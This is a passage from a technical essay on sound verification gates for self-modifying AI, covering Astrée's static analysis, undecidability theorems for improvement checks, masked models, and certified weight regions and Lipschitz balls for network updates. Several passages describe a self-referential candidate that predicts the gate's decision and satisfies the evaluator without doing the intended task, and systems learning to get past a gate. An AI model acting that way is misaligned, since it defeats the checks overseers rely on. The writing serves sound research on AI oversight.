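Rounding is a problem for soundness as well as precision. Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so some ordinary rules of algebra fail. An example program from École Normale Supérieure adds 10<sup>21</sup> to a number near 10<sup>38</sup>, subtracts 10<sup>21</sup> from the same original number, and prints the difference between the two results. It prints 0 instead of 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Astrée therefore treats each floating-point operation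 as an exact operation plus a small unknown error, with a bound that follows from the floating-point standard. This lets its domains use ordinary algebra.

Astrée's own calculations also involve rounding, so it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This is sound, but it can make a correct invariant fail its test. In the loop `x = 0.9 * x + 35`, an upper bound of exactly 350 might come out slightly above 350 after one pass. Blanchet and colleagues have the analyser slightly enlarge its ranges while it searches for an invariant, which leaves slack for the final test.

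Some values would stay within fixed limits in exact arithmetic but drift slowly because of rounding. Each tick might add another tiny error, so no fixed bound is an invariant, and the analyser would raise an overflow alarm. Astrée has a domain whose bounds depend on the number of ticks so far. Cousot and colleagues give an example that runs for at most 3.6 million ticks, or ten hours at 100 ticks per second. With a relative error of about 10<sup>−7</sup> per tick, a variable that starts between −20 and 20 stays within ±30.72. So the operating-time limit that the user supplies to bound counters also bounds the effect of rounding.

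All these domains contribute to a single invariant for the main loop. For the main program in Blanchet and colleagues' study, the invariant filled a text file of more than 4.5 megabytes. It included about 9,600 numerical ranges, 38,300 octagon constraints, 25,400 facts about the clock, 1,900 ellipses and 100 decision trees. It also contained over 16,000 floating-point constants. At most 550 of these appeared in the program's text, so Astrée had to compute the rest.

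### Why an analyser needs a theory of its subject

Feret measured how much the filter domains matter by analysing the same 132,000-line program three times. With intervals, octagons and decision trees but no filter domain, the analyser raised 639 alarms. Adding a simple filter abstraction, which included the ellipses, reduced the alarms to 10, and the more accurate version reduced them to 6. Feret found that changing three lines of the program would remove the last six alarms without altering what the program did.

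Giving the analyser the correct bounds would not have worked. Cousot and colleagues point out that the interval domain cannot use them, because they are true but not stable. If the output starts within ±1,327, interval arithmetic would again allow the next output to be more than twice as large. A useful invariant must be strong enough to guarantee that it still holds after the next tick, and the analyser needs a domain that can express it.

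Discovering the ellipse automatically would also have been hard, because a program that refined the analysis after each false alarm would have had to invent both the shape and the algorithms for calculating with it. Bertrane and colleagues call filters "an example of impossible automatic refinement". Many straight lines could approximate an ellipse, but choosing the right lines is almost as difficult as finding the ellipse.

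Control theory, however, already explained which shape to look for. By Lyapunov's theorem, every stable linear system has a quadratic function that proves its stability, as *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) notes. Q is a function of this kind. Once researchers knew what form the invariant would take, they could automate more of the search:

- Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues, in *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems*, extended the approach from filters to a broader class of linear controllers.
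- Oulamara and Venet (2015), in *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation*, used an optimisation technique that finds ellipsoids in more dimensions and also produces proofs that the calculations are correct.
- *From Design to Implementation* (2013) describes a tool that carries knowledge about a controller from its design into the generated code, where it helps the analysis. The tool handled a fairly narrow class of controllers and left the effects of floating-point rounding for later work.

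Some kinds of code need their own domains. Aerospace programs often represent orientations as quaternions, groups of four numbers with special multiplication rules. Bertrane and colleagues found it hard to rule out overflow in these calculations without tracking the length of each quaternion, so they built a domain that tracks it. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 19.04* introduced a domain for finite-state machines, which are programs that move between a fixed set of modes.

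A gate for self-modifications would depend on such theories too. If a proposed change implements a well-understood calculation, the gate's designers may find the form of the invariant in a textbook. If nobody has a mathematical account of why the new code works, the designers have no such guide, and the gate will probably return "don't know".

AI systems can already do part of the design work. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write abstract versions of the operations used in neural networks. An automatic solver then either proved the soundness condition for every possible description or found a counterexample, which the system returned to the model for another attempt. One early candidate was for HardSigmoid, a function whose graph is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. The candidate used the same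 straight line as both the upper and the lower bound, and the solver rejected it. The system later found a sound version, although none had been published for that domain. Because the solver checks each proposal, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The models did not have to discover what kind of fact the proof would need, though, because the user still had to supply the domain.

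## Choosing a property that a gate can check

Airbus, Astrée's first user, wanted to see what a tool could prove before anyone paid for a formal specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. Mauborgne (2004) explains in *Astrée: Verification of Absence of Run-Time Error* that this request determined which errors Astrée reports.

The designers could take much of the specification from the international C standard, which already lists operations with undefined results. Cousot and colleagues call the absence of run-time errors an "implicit specification", which also includes a company's programming guidelines. For example, a guideline may require a 16-bit number to stay between −32,768 and 32,767 even on a processor that handles overflow predictably.

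After most of these errors, C no longer defines the program's behavior, so other proofs about the source code can't be relied on either. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, add that an out-of-bounds access may let a program do serious damage before anything detects a failure.

Proving that a program also does its particular job takes more work. Airbus's unit proof requires engineers to write formal requirements, and Souyris and colleagues say that its proofs are not automatic in general.

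A gate can reuse the standard's approach for the code around an AI model, because other programming languages also define which operations are errors. No comparable document lists the answers that a language model must never give. But an AI system usually comes with a memory budget, a list of files and services it may use, and a required output format. People already write these for other reasons, so a gate's designer can start from them.

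### Three questions about a property

Three questions help to sort the candidates:

- Can someone state the property about the artefact alone? The artefact is whatever the self-modification would install, such as a program or a set of weights.
- Can an invariant express it? An invariant describes the state of one run at a given moment, so it suits rules of the form "this never happens".
- Does checking it need a model of the world outside the artefact?

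| Property | Stated about the artefact alone? | Expressible as an invariant? | Needs a model of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | Yes | Yes | No, if the program manages its own memory |
| Time limit | Yes in steps, no in seconds | Yes, with a counter | Only for limits in seconds |
| Permissions | Yes, given a list of allowed operations | Yes | A description of what each operation does |
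| Information flow | Yes, given a list of secrets | Only for two copies of the program together | A description of what outsiders can see |
| Output range | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, for the range of inputs |
| "Is an improvement" | No, it needs the old version and a score | Depends on the score | Usually |
| "Keeps its goals" | Only if the goals are a separate part | No known form for neural networks | Usually |
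| "Does no harm" | No | No | Yes |

The wording of a time limit determines whether it depends on the world outside the program. "Finishes within a million steps" depends only on the program, but "finishes within 10 milliseconds" also depends on the hardware. aiT, the tool Airbus uses to bound execution times, therefore includes a model of the processor and its memory controller. Engineers can build such a model because other engineers designed the chip. They have no comparable model of a third-party server, so an agent's code should stop waiting for a reply from one after a fixed time.

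Rules about permissions work well as invariants because a single forbidden operation breaks them at a definite moment. They also suit a monitor, software that watches a running program and blocks forbidden operations. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give a theorem from 2000 by the computer scientist Fred Schneider: a monitor that judges a run only by what has happened so far can enforce only rules of this kind, called safety properties. If every proposal must run under a monitor, the gate only needs to prove that the new code cannot bypass the monitor.

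Information flow is harder. Suppose that `salary` is secret in this program:

```
if salary > 50000:
    send("A")
else:
    send("B")
```

Neither message is forbidden, and no single run shows anything wrong. The leak appears only when runs are compared, because the message depends on whether the salary exceeds 50,000, and anyone who reads it learns which is the case. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements that can compare several runs, and points out that properties of single runs cannot express secure information flow.

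An analyser can still check many such requirements by treating two copies of the program as one larger program. The copies receive the same public inputs but different secrets:

```
message1 = program(public, secret1)
message2 = program(public, secret2)
assert message1 == message2
```

The last line is an ordinary property of the larger program, so an invariant can express it. The analysis then needs twice as many variables and an abstract domain that can relate one copy to the other. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* extends this technique to a larger class of requirements, using tools that check high-level designs.

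A designer can easily guarantee an output range by adding a final step that replaces any number above 1 with 1 and any number below 0 with 0. The range then holds for all weights, so the gate only has to check that the final step is still there.

The property "keeps its goals" presupposes that the goals are somewhere in the artefact. If a planning program uses a separate function to score outcomes, a gate can check that a proposal leaves the function's text unchanged. This guarantee is weak because the new code might not call the function, or might pass it false descriptions of the outcomes. A neural network usually has no separate part that contains its goals, so the gate has no text to compare.

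The property "does no harm" has two problems. One is undecidability. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it would harm people. That result doesn't rule out a gate that may return "don't know". The more serious problem is that nobody has an exact definition of harm.

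Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no finite specification can supply one. Young treats the truth about harm as a random quantity O, with uncertainty H(O). If S is the specification, the information it carries about O is I(O; S), and Young's claim is that

I(O; S) < H(O).

By definition, I(O; S) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once S is known. I(O; S) is therefore strictly less than H(O) exactly when some uncertainty remains, so the result mostly restates the assumption that harm is ambiguous. The result also concerns an average, so a specification that leaves many cases open may still settle others.

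A sound gate can work with those settled cases, because its rule can be much stricter than the concept behind it. Young proposes hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever the software does. Engineers don't need to define harm to verify that a robot arm never exceeds a set speed, but somebody still has to judge whether that speed is safe.

### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

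Most automated gates are meant to pick out improvements, and Moser and colleagues study that task with a deliberately simple score. The score J(p) of a program `p` is 1 if `p` halts and returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A new version `q` is an improvement on `p` if J(q) > J(p). The gate V must always finish and answer either "accept" or "reject".

Theorem 1 states that no such gate is both sound and complete. To prove it, let `p` be a program that returns 0, so that J(p) = 0, and consider this candidate:

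```
def q(x):
    if V(p, q) == "accept":
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

If the gate accepts `q`, then `q` returns 0 and is no better than `p`, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects `q`, then `q` returns 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is incomplete. These are the only two cases because V always finishes with one of the two answers.

The call `V(p, q)` requires `q` to have access to its own text. In practice, a program can read its own file. In the mathematical model, Kleene's recursion theorem provides this access. A template can turn any text `e` into the program "run V on `p` and `e`, then do the opposite". The theorem guarantees that some program `q` behaves exactly like the program the template makes from `q`'s own text.

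The construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another, such as an agent's expected reward in a simulated world. Rice's theorem already gives this result for a fixed `p`, but the new proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the gate by predicting its decision. Moser and colleagues see `q` as the formal counterpart of an AI system that learns to satisfy its evaluator without doing the intended task.

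Theorem 1 also limits gates that use randomness. Suppose V tosses coins, finishes for every sequence of tosses, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. Another program could then work through all the sequences and return the more common answer. That program would be a gate that never errs, which Theorem 1 rules out.

Keeping the gate's code secret helps only against some proposers. A proposer who cannot see the code cannot write `q` directly, but `q` still exists, and the proposer may learn to predict the gate's output by watching which changes the gate accepts. The theorem applies only to fully automatic procedures, so it does not cover gates that consult a person.

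Theorem 2 shows that finding a single improvement is, in general, no easier than judging every candidate. In the theorem, a search program receives the current version `p` and the code of a generator that lists proposals. The program must always finish and return either an improvement from the list or "none found", and it may return "none found" only if the list contains no improvement.

To make the search program fail, Moser and colleagues build a generator that lists one candidate and then repeats `p` forever. The candidate runs the search program on this same generator. If the search program chooses the candidate, the candidate returns 0 and is worthless. If the search program returns `p` or "none found" instead, the candidate returns 1 and is the only listed program that improves on `p`, so the search program's answer is wrong.

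### What time limits restore

Theorem 3 recovers both guarantees by changing the question. Instead of J, it uses a bounded score J<sub>T</sub>, which is 1 only if the program returns 1 within T steps. The search program considers at most B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps to generate each one. It then works as follows:

1. Run the current version for at most T steps and note its score.
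2. Generate the next proposal, skipping it if generation takes too long.
3. Run the proposal for at most T steps.
4. Return it if its score is higher. Otherwise go back to step 2 until B proposals have had their turn.

This procedure always finishes, returns only improvements in J<sub>T</sub>, and finds an improvement whenever the B proposals include one and the generator produces them all in time. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the search program can compute them in advance. Moser and colleagues also wrote versions of all three theorems for the proof checker Lean.

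The self-referential candidate from Theorem 2 no longer works, because it would have to run the search program, which has to run the candidate. Suppose the candidate finished in t steps, with t no larger than T. The search program inside it would simulate all t steps and do other work, so the candidate would need more than t steps. This is a contradiction, so the candidate cannot finish within T steps and its bounded score is 0.

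The guarantee is modest because it amounts to running each candidate on a chosen test with a time limit, T. It covers only that test, whereas Astrée's proofs cover every sequence of inputs within the declared ranges. A change can also raise the test score while making the system worse at tasks that take longer than T.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in an environment, but only if they assume a complete model of it. The agent must have finitely many actions and observations, a limited number of moves, and a time limit for each move. The model must also give every probability and reward as an exact fraction. The gate can then calculate the expected reward by going through every possible history. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 moves, there may be 10<sup>20</sup> histories, so the calculation is possible in principle but would take a great deal of computation.

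The exact fractions matter because no algorithm can always decide whether two computable real numbers are equal. If rewards are arbitrary real numbers, a gate can approximate two scores to any precision and may still never determine which is larger. It can still be sound if it accepts a change only when the approximations prove an advantage of at least a fixed margin.

### Answering "don't know" and asking for proofs

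Theorem 1 does not rule out a gate that may return "don't know", because such a gate gives up completeness. When the candidate `q` calls the gate for a verdict, the gate returns "don't know" and `q` returns 1, so the gate has missed a real improvement but has not approved anything bad.

Such a gate can require a proof from each proposer that the new version scores higher, and accept the change only if a fixed, sound proof checker confirms the proof. Moser and colleagues cite the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, as the standard example. The machine rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected reward.

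However, any gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. This is because a program can list every change the gate would accept, by trying all pairs of programs with all possible proofs, but no program can list every real improvement.

To see why, let `q` be the program that simply returns 1. For any program `m` and input `w`, let `p` be this program:

```
def p(x):
    m(w)
    return 1
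```

If `m` halts on `w`, `p` already scores 1, so `q` is no improvement. If `m` runs forever, `p` scores 0 and `q` is an improvement. Searching a complete list of improvements for `q` would therefore eventually confirm every case in which `m` runs forever, and running `m` confirms every case in which it halts. Doing both at once would solve the halting problem, so no such list exists.

Because the gate is sound, its list contains only real improvements, so the list must leave some out. It must leave out infinitely many, because if it left out only finitely many, someone could add those by hand and complete the list.

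For this simple score, the loss matters little to an engineer. If the old version halts with some output other than 1 and the new version returns 1, a record of the two runs proves the improvement. The unprovable cases are those where the old version never halts, and an engineer can avoid them by putting a time limit on the current system. The difficulty returns when the score depends on how the system behaves on every possible input, because no finite set of runs can then show what the new version does.

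### Building from components that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop their earlier proposal to build AI systems only from parts already proved to be aligned. They assume that somebody has written a judge, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They call a system aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. The starting models and operations must provably have this property, and combining them must preserve it.

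The method works well for halting, because any finite sequence of steps that each halt also halts. But the judge may reject a sequence of components even if it approves each one. Suppose the judge accepts any output that differs from the input by at most 1. A component that adds 1 passes, but two of them in a row add 2 and fail. Each way of combining components therefore needs its own proof that it preserves approval. Melo and colleagues leave it to future work to apply the method to language models.

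They do give one construction that works for any model that halts:

```
def masked_model(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o):
        return o
    return default(i)
```

Here `default(i)` is some output that the judge is sure to approve, such as a refusal. As long as the judge also halts, it approves every output of the masked model. Limiting a network's output to numbers between 0 and 1 is a simple case of the same idea.

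The construction is attractive for a gate because its proof does not refer to the model's weights. Even if a proposal changed every weight, the gate would only have to check that the new model halts and that the mask is still in place. But a bad model might return the default output nearly every time, and the guarantee covers only what the judge can recognise. Melo and colleagues accept that writing the judge is the main difficulty, and the mask does not remove that difficulty for a property such as "does no harm".

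Halting is necessary here because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. It also makes exhaustive checking possible in principle if the inputs have a fixed length of L bits, since there are then 2<sup>L</sup> cases. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable as well, but that also requires a fixed input length, as the earlier example of halting programs that return 0 on every input shows.

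Even then, exhaustive checking is practical only for very small inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest that 2<sup>80</sup> cases is tractable, but a computer checking a billion cases per second would take about 38 million years.

Agents create a further problem. A language model normally stops after a fixed number of words, but an agent calls the model in a loop that may not stop. Melo and colleagues suggest either a global counter that forces the whole system into a final state, or a reward that falls over time until the penalty for continuing exceeds the value of any result. The counter is the stronger guarantee because it works whatever the agent does, whereas the falling reward stops only an agent that actually maximises it.

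Even with a counter, a judge that checks one output at a time can miss their combined effect. For example, if it approves every purchase below $100, an agent could make a thousand of them. Enforcing a rule about total spending would need a judge that keeps a record of earlier actions.

Melo and colleagues state that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that checking even a single finite system can take an impractical amount of time in the worst case. It also objects that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for whatever it becomes next, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds in all finite configurations. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

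The objection about time is right, but the conclusion about lasting certificates is too strong. A gate doesn't have to decide the question for all possible successors if it can refuse those outside a chosen family. In the family of masked models, every update can change the weights and the answers, and the judge still approves every output as long as each new model halts and the mask and judge stay the same.

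## Restricting changes to a network's weights

Feed-forward networks, the simplest neural networks, suit over-approximation well. Numbers pass once through a fixed series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds another adjustable number called a bias, and applies a simple function to the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. All these operations have sound counterparts for ranges. The network also has no loops, so the analyser does not have to find an invariant.

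The difficulty is that the range computed for each unit is usually a little too wide. The next layer can magnify the excess, and after many layers the output range may be too wide to prove anything. Astrée's designers could recover lost precision by using theories of filters and counters, because engineers had written the flight code for a known purpose. Nobody designs the individual weights of a trained network, so an analyst has no similar account of what each unit does.

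### One calculation for many updates

This network has a single unit between its input and its output:

```
h = ReLU(2*x - 1)
y = 1.5*h
```

The input `x` lies between 0 and 1, and `y` must never exceed 2. `2*x - 1` therefore lies in [−1, 1], which puts `h` in [0, 1] and `y` in [0, 1.5], so the network meets the requirement.

A gate could repeat this calculation for every proposed update, or it could do the calculation once using ranges for the weights. Suppose an update may move each of the numbers 2, −1 and 1.5 by up to 0.1. The largest possible `h` is then 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, and the largest possible `y` is 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92. Every update within these limits is safe for every allowed input. From then on, the gate only has to compare three numbers with their limits, regardless of how the AI system arrived at the update.

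If each number may move by 0.2, the same calculation gives (2.2 − 0.8) × 1.7 = 2.38. A network with those weights does output 2.38 when `x` is 1, so this is not a false alarm. The largest limit that works for all three numbers is about 0.118. Some harmless updates exceed it. For example, raising only the last weight to 1.9 gives an output of at most 1.9, but the gate would return "don't know".

The limits can also differ from one weight to another. If the gate freezes the first weight and the bias, the last weight can rise by up to 0.5. If it freezes the last weight instead, the first weight and the bias can each rise by only about 0.17.

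### False alarms and how to reduce them

Now take two identical units and subtract one from the other:

```
h1 = ReLU(2*x - 1)
h2 = ReLU(2*x - 1)
y  = h1 - h2
```

The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows `h1` to be 1 while `h2` is 0, and so gives `y` the range [−1, 1]. If `y` must stay below 0.1, the analyser raises a false alarm. Large networks contain many units that depend on the same inputs, so this kind of error can occur in many places.

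A linear relaxation keeps some of the connection by enclosing each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Write z for 2x − 1. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which is simply x. It is also never below the line az, for any slope a from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for `h1` and the lower line for `h2` gives

y ≤ x − a(2x − 1).

With a = 0 or a = 1, this bound can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With a = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5. Verifiers can search for good slopes automatically. As with Astrée's widening thresholds, a bad choice makes the result less precise but cannot make it unsound.

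The bound of 0.5 is still too high for the requirement, but branch-and-bound can lower it by splitting the problem into cases. Both units output 0 if `x` is at most 0.5 and 2x − 1 if `x` is larger, so the difference is 0 in each case and the alarm disappears. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so in exact arithmetic enough splitting can settle any requirement that compares a ReLU network's outputs with fixed limits. But each unit that might fall on either piece can double the number of cases, and 300 such units can produce about 10<sup>90</sup>. Verifiers therefore compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are inconclusive.

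Developers can also train a network so that its computed bounds are tight. These bounds change smoothly as the weights change, so training can add a penalty whenever the computed range violates the requirement. This approach, called certified training, adapts the network to the analyser, much as coding rules adapt flight software.

The drawback is lower accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proved that no allowed pixel change would alter the label. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

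| Network | Allowed change to each colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images on which time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Requiring a proof against larger changes lowered the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. For the smaller changes, the wide network was slightly more accurate than the standard one but harder to verify, and the verifier ran out of time on it more than twice as often.

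### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a requirement on the outputs and a time limit. A tool can answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, used linear relaxations with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. An intentionally simple entry that used linear relaxations without splitting, and ran without a graphics processor, found 544 proofs.

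Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for Vibecheck, one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for the tool in fourth place, counting as wrong any answer that lacked a required counterexample. These counts are a weak test of soundness because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and discover a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some problems therefore have answers known in advance or counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

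The difficulty of a problem depends on the range of inputs as well as on the network's size. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but some of the problems for that network allowed only one pixel of an image to change. Many of the image problems concern only whether small changes to one picture could alter its label. One set of control problems, by contrast, covers every state a simulated machine can be in, but those networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

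ACAS Xu, one of the older benchmarks, comes from aviation. It is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. The first verification attempts took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply computed values by one another, while ordinary layers multiply them by fixed weights, and they contain several functions with curved graphs. The contest's main transformer problems use two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. To make verification feasible, their designers kept the networks shallow and narrow and replaced the standard layer normalisation with a simpler component. The networks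 label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the problems allow each colour value to change by only 1.

The contest has a text benchmark in which a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the lists. The proof concerns only the small classifier and covers a box around the lists for some known rewordings of a sentence. A new rewording may fall outside that box. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, on an abstract domain for large GPT models. Even a precise analysis of one pass through such a model would leave the later passes to analyze, because a language model runs once for each word or part of a word and feeds its output back in.

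A gate could run one of these verifiers on every proposed network. That would allow large changes to the weights, but each network would need a new proof. A region of weights like the one in the first example needs only one proof, made in advance.

### Certified regions of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such regions for trained networks. Their requirement is usually a minimum accuracy on the task that the network has already learned, and the method has five steps:

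1. Train the network on the first task and set the minimum accuracy.
2. Give every weight a lower and an upper limit, which together form a box. For each example in a set of held-back data, compute the range of the network's outputs over the whole box. The example counts as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer.
3. Enlarge the box by gradient steps, with a penalty when accuracy falls below the minimum. This step uses a smooth substitute for accuracy.
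4. Check the finished box using true accuracy.
5. During later training, move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

If the network learns several tasks in turn, its weights must stay inside the boxes for all the earlier ones. Computing the output ranges takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. In a test with two tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

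The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. A publisher could therefore let customers train its model further and still guarantee some of the model's original behaviour. Screening training data gives no such guarantee, because data that passes the screen can still move the weights anywhere.

Unlike the proof for the one-unit network, this one covers a sample of inputs instead of a whole range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore add a statistical margin. To guarantee an accuracy A on new data from the same source with confidence 1 − β, the certified accuracy on N examples must be at least

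A + √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

For 99% confidence and 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% requires a certified accuracy of 94.8%. With 10,000 examples, 91.5% is enough. The formula assumes that nobody used these examples to choose the box, and it provides no guarantee for an individual input.

The largest box was not the most useful. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then had to learn two more while staying in its box. Its accuracy on the new digits averaged only 20%, apparently because the optimisation had widened the limits for weights that hardly affected the output and left little room for the ones that mattered. The researchers then used a sample of the new digits to find the weights that would matter for them, and froze 82.5% of all the weights. Accuracy on the new digits rose to 73%, although it varied widely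 between runs. Without a sample of the new task, the best result was 39%. Designers of such a gate would therefore do much better if they knew roughly what the system was going to learn.

For large models, the experiments certified only a small final part. In one experiment, commercial language models turned text into lists of numbers, and a single trainable layer used these to detect hate speech. The researchers certified a box for that layer and retrained it on five other collections of text. The boxes guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task and still left the layer room to learn, but the language models never changed.

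Certifying changes to early layers is much harder. The method works in principle for a network of any size, but the bounds become looser as networks grow deeper and wider. Changes to early layers pass through all the later ones, so the optimisation may leave the early layers almost no room to change. In the one-unit network, the last weight had three times as much room as the numbers before it. If a new skill requires the early layers to represent their input differently, a box of this kind will probably exclude the changes that skill needs.

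### A ball of approved weights

The gate that Scrivens proposes uses a ball instead of a box. It starts from weights that have passed a safety check with a margin m, the amount by which some measured quantity could worsen before breaking the requirement. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the weights by a distance d changes the quantity by at most L × d. The gate approves an update if its distance from the original weights is less than

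r = m / L.

The quantity then changes by less than L × m/L = m, so the requirement still holds. Checking a proposal takes one distance calculation.

The proof is correct, but L must be valid everywhere in the ball. In the one-unit network, measuring L only at the centre can make the gate approve an update that breaks the output limit of 2. The margin at the centre is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Close to the original weights, `y` changes by at most 2.345 per unit of distance, which suggests a radius of 0.213. The gate would therefore approve the update to 2.136, −0.864 and 1.59, which lies at a distance of 0.212, but the output then reaches 2.02. This L is too small because `y` becomes more sensitive as the weights grow. With L = 2.7, which is valid throughout the resulting ball of radius 0.185, the gate is sound.

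Scrivens tested the gate on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using low-rank updates. Each of GPT-2's 12 layers has a 768 × 2,304 weight matrix that prepares the inputs for attention. A low-rank update keeps this matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, here 768 × 4 and 4 × 2,304. This reduces the adjustable numbers from about 1.8 million to 12,288 per layer, or 147,456 in all. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3.

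All 50 random updates inside the ball were safe, and the gate accepted 35.2% of the safe updates in the test. Both results are weaker than they look:

- The percentage depends on how the test points were chosen. Of 100 further updates outside the ball, 92 were safe, and 50/(50 + 92) is 35.2%. With 100 test points inside the ball instead of 50, all of them safe, the figure would have been 52%.
- The radius did not come from the formula. The estimated L was 0.168, so m/L is about 97, but the test capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the original vector of adjustable numbers. Eight of the updates outside the ball were unsafe. If any of them lay within a distance of 97, the estimate of L was wrong.
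- Fifty successes are not many. Even if about 6% of random updates in the ball were unsafe, there would still be a 5% chance of drawing 50 safe ones. Updates from training, or from a system trying to get past the gate, are not random either.

L was estimated by sampling 100 random directions and multiplying the result by 5 for safety. In a space of 147,456 dimensions, that sample could easily miss a steep direction. Nothing proves that a factor of 5 is enough, so the gate is not sound until someone finds a provable constant. Scrivens calls the zero risk at this scale conditional on the estimate and regards finding such a constant as an open engineering problem.

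A formula in the same paper suggests how small the radius would have to be for a proof. For GPT-2 it gives 0.00018 per layer, which is about 14,000 times smaller than 2.53 and enough for three or four training steps. Even this is probably too large, because the figure matches 0.3/(12 × 142.5), a margin divided by the number of layers and the constant for one layer. That calculation omits the factor by which later layers can amplify a change, although the formula's derivation includes it.

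Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, reports bounds calculated from the equations of small simulated robot controllers, with up to 17,408 parameters. The calculated bounds give a much smaller ball than an estimated constant does. For the largest controller, the radius was 0.00003 instead of 0.0238. All the sampled updates inside the balls were safe for a fixed list of start and target positions.

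Estimated constants did let unsafe updates through in another experiment, with a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. The gate moved its ball as the controller improved. Four of the five runs had no false approvals, but in the fifth the gate approved 6 unsafe updates in 400 checks.

The largest experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and low-rank updates with about 1.3 million adjustable numbers. Whenever training left the current ball, the system ran a safety test before starting a new one. A 10-prompt test detected no problems in 200 steps. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and its score at the end was 0.98, which counted as unsafe.

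The radius calculation used a margin of 1.0, although a drop of 0.02 was enough to make the model unsafe. Also, if the score is the share of prompts passed, as 0.98 suggests, it jumps by 0.02 whenever one answer changes from pass to fail, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A sound version of this gate would need a measure of safety that varies smoothly, and finding one may be harder than computing L.

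### What the restrictions cost

Most of these methods avoid hard questions by ruling out some changes in advance. The table lists the main restrictions and what an AI system loses under each.

| Restriction | How it helps the proof | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed architecture | The operations and their order are known before any update | No new layers, components or ways of connecting them |
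| Small updates | One proof covers every update in the region | Skills that need larger changes are out of reach |
| Low-rank updates | Far fewer numbers to bound | Each matrix can change in only a few independent ways |
| Frozen early layers | Errors in the bounds have fewer layers in which to grow | The network must build new skills from the features it already computes |
| Bounded inputs | Every calculation starts from a finite range | The system must reject or adjust other inputs, or lose the guarantee |
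| A property of the outputs | The analyser can compare the final range with a limit | No direct loss, but the proof leaves out anything the outputs do not show |
| Training for tight bounds | Fewer false alarms | Lower accuracy, as in the image classifiers |

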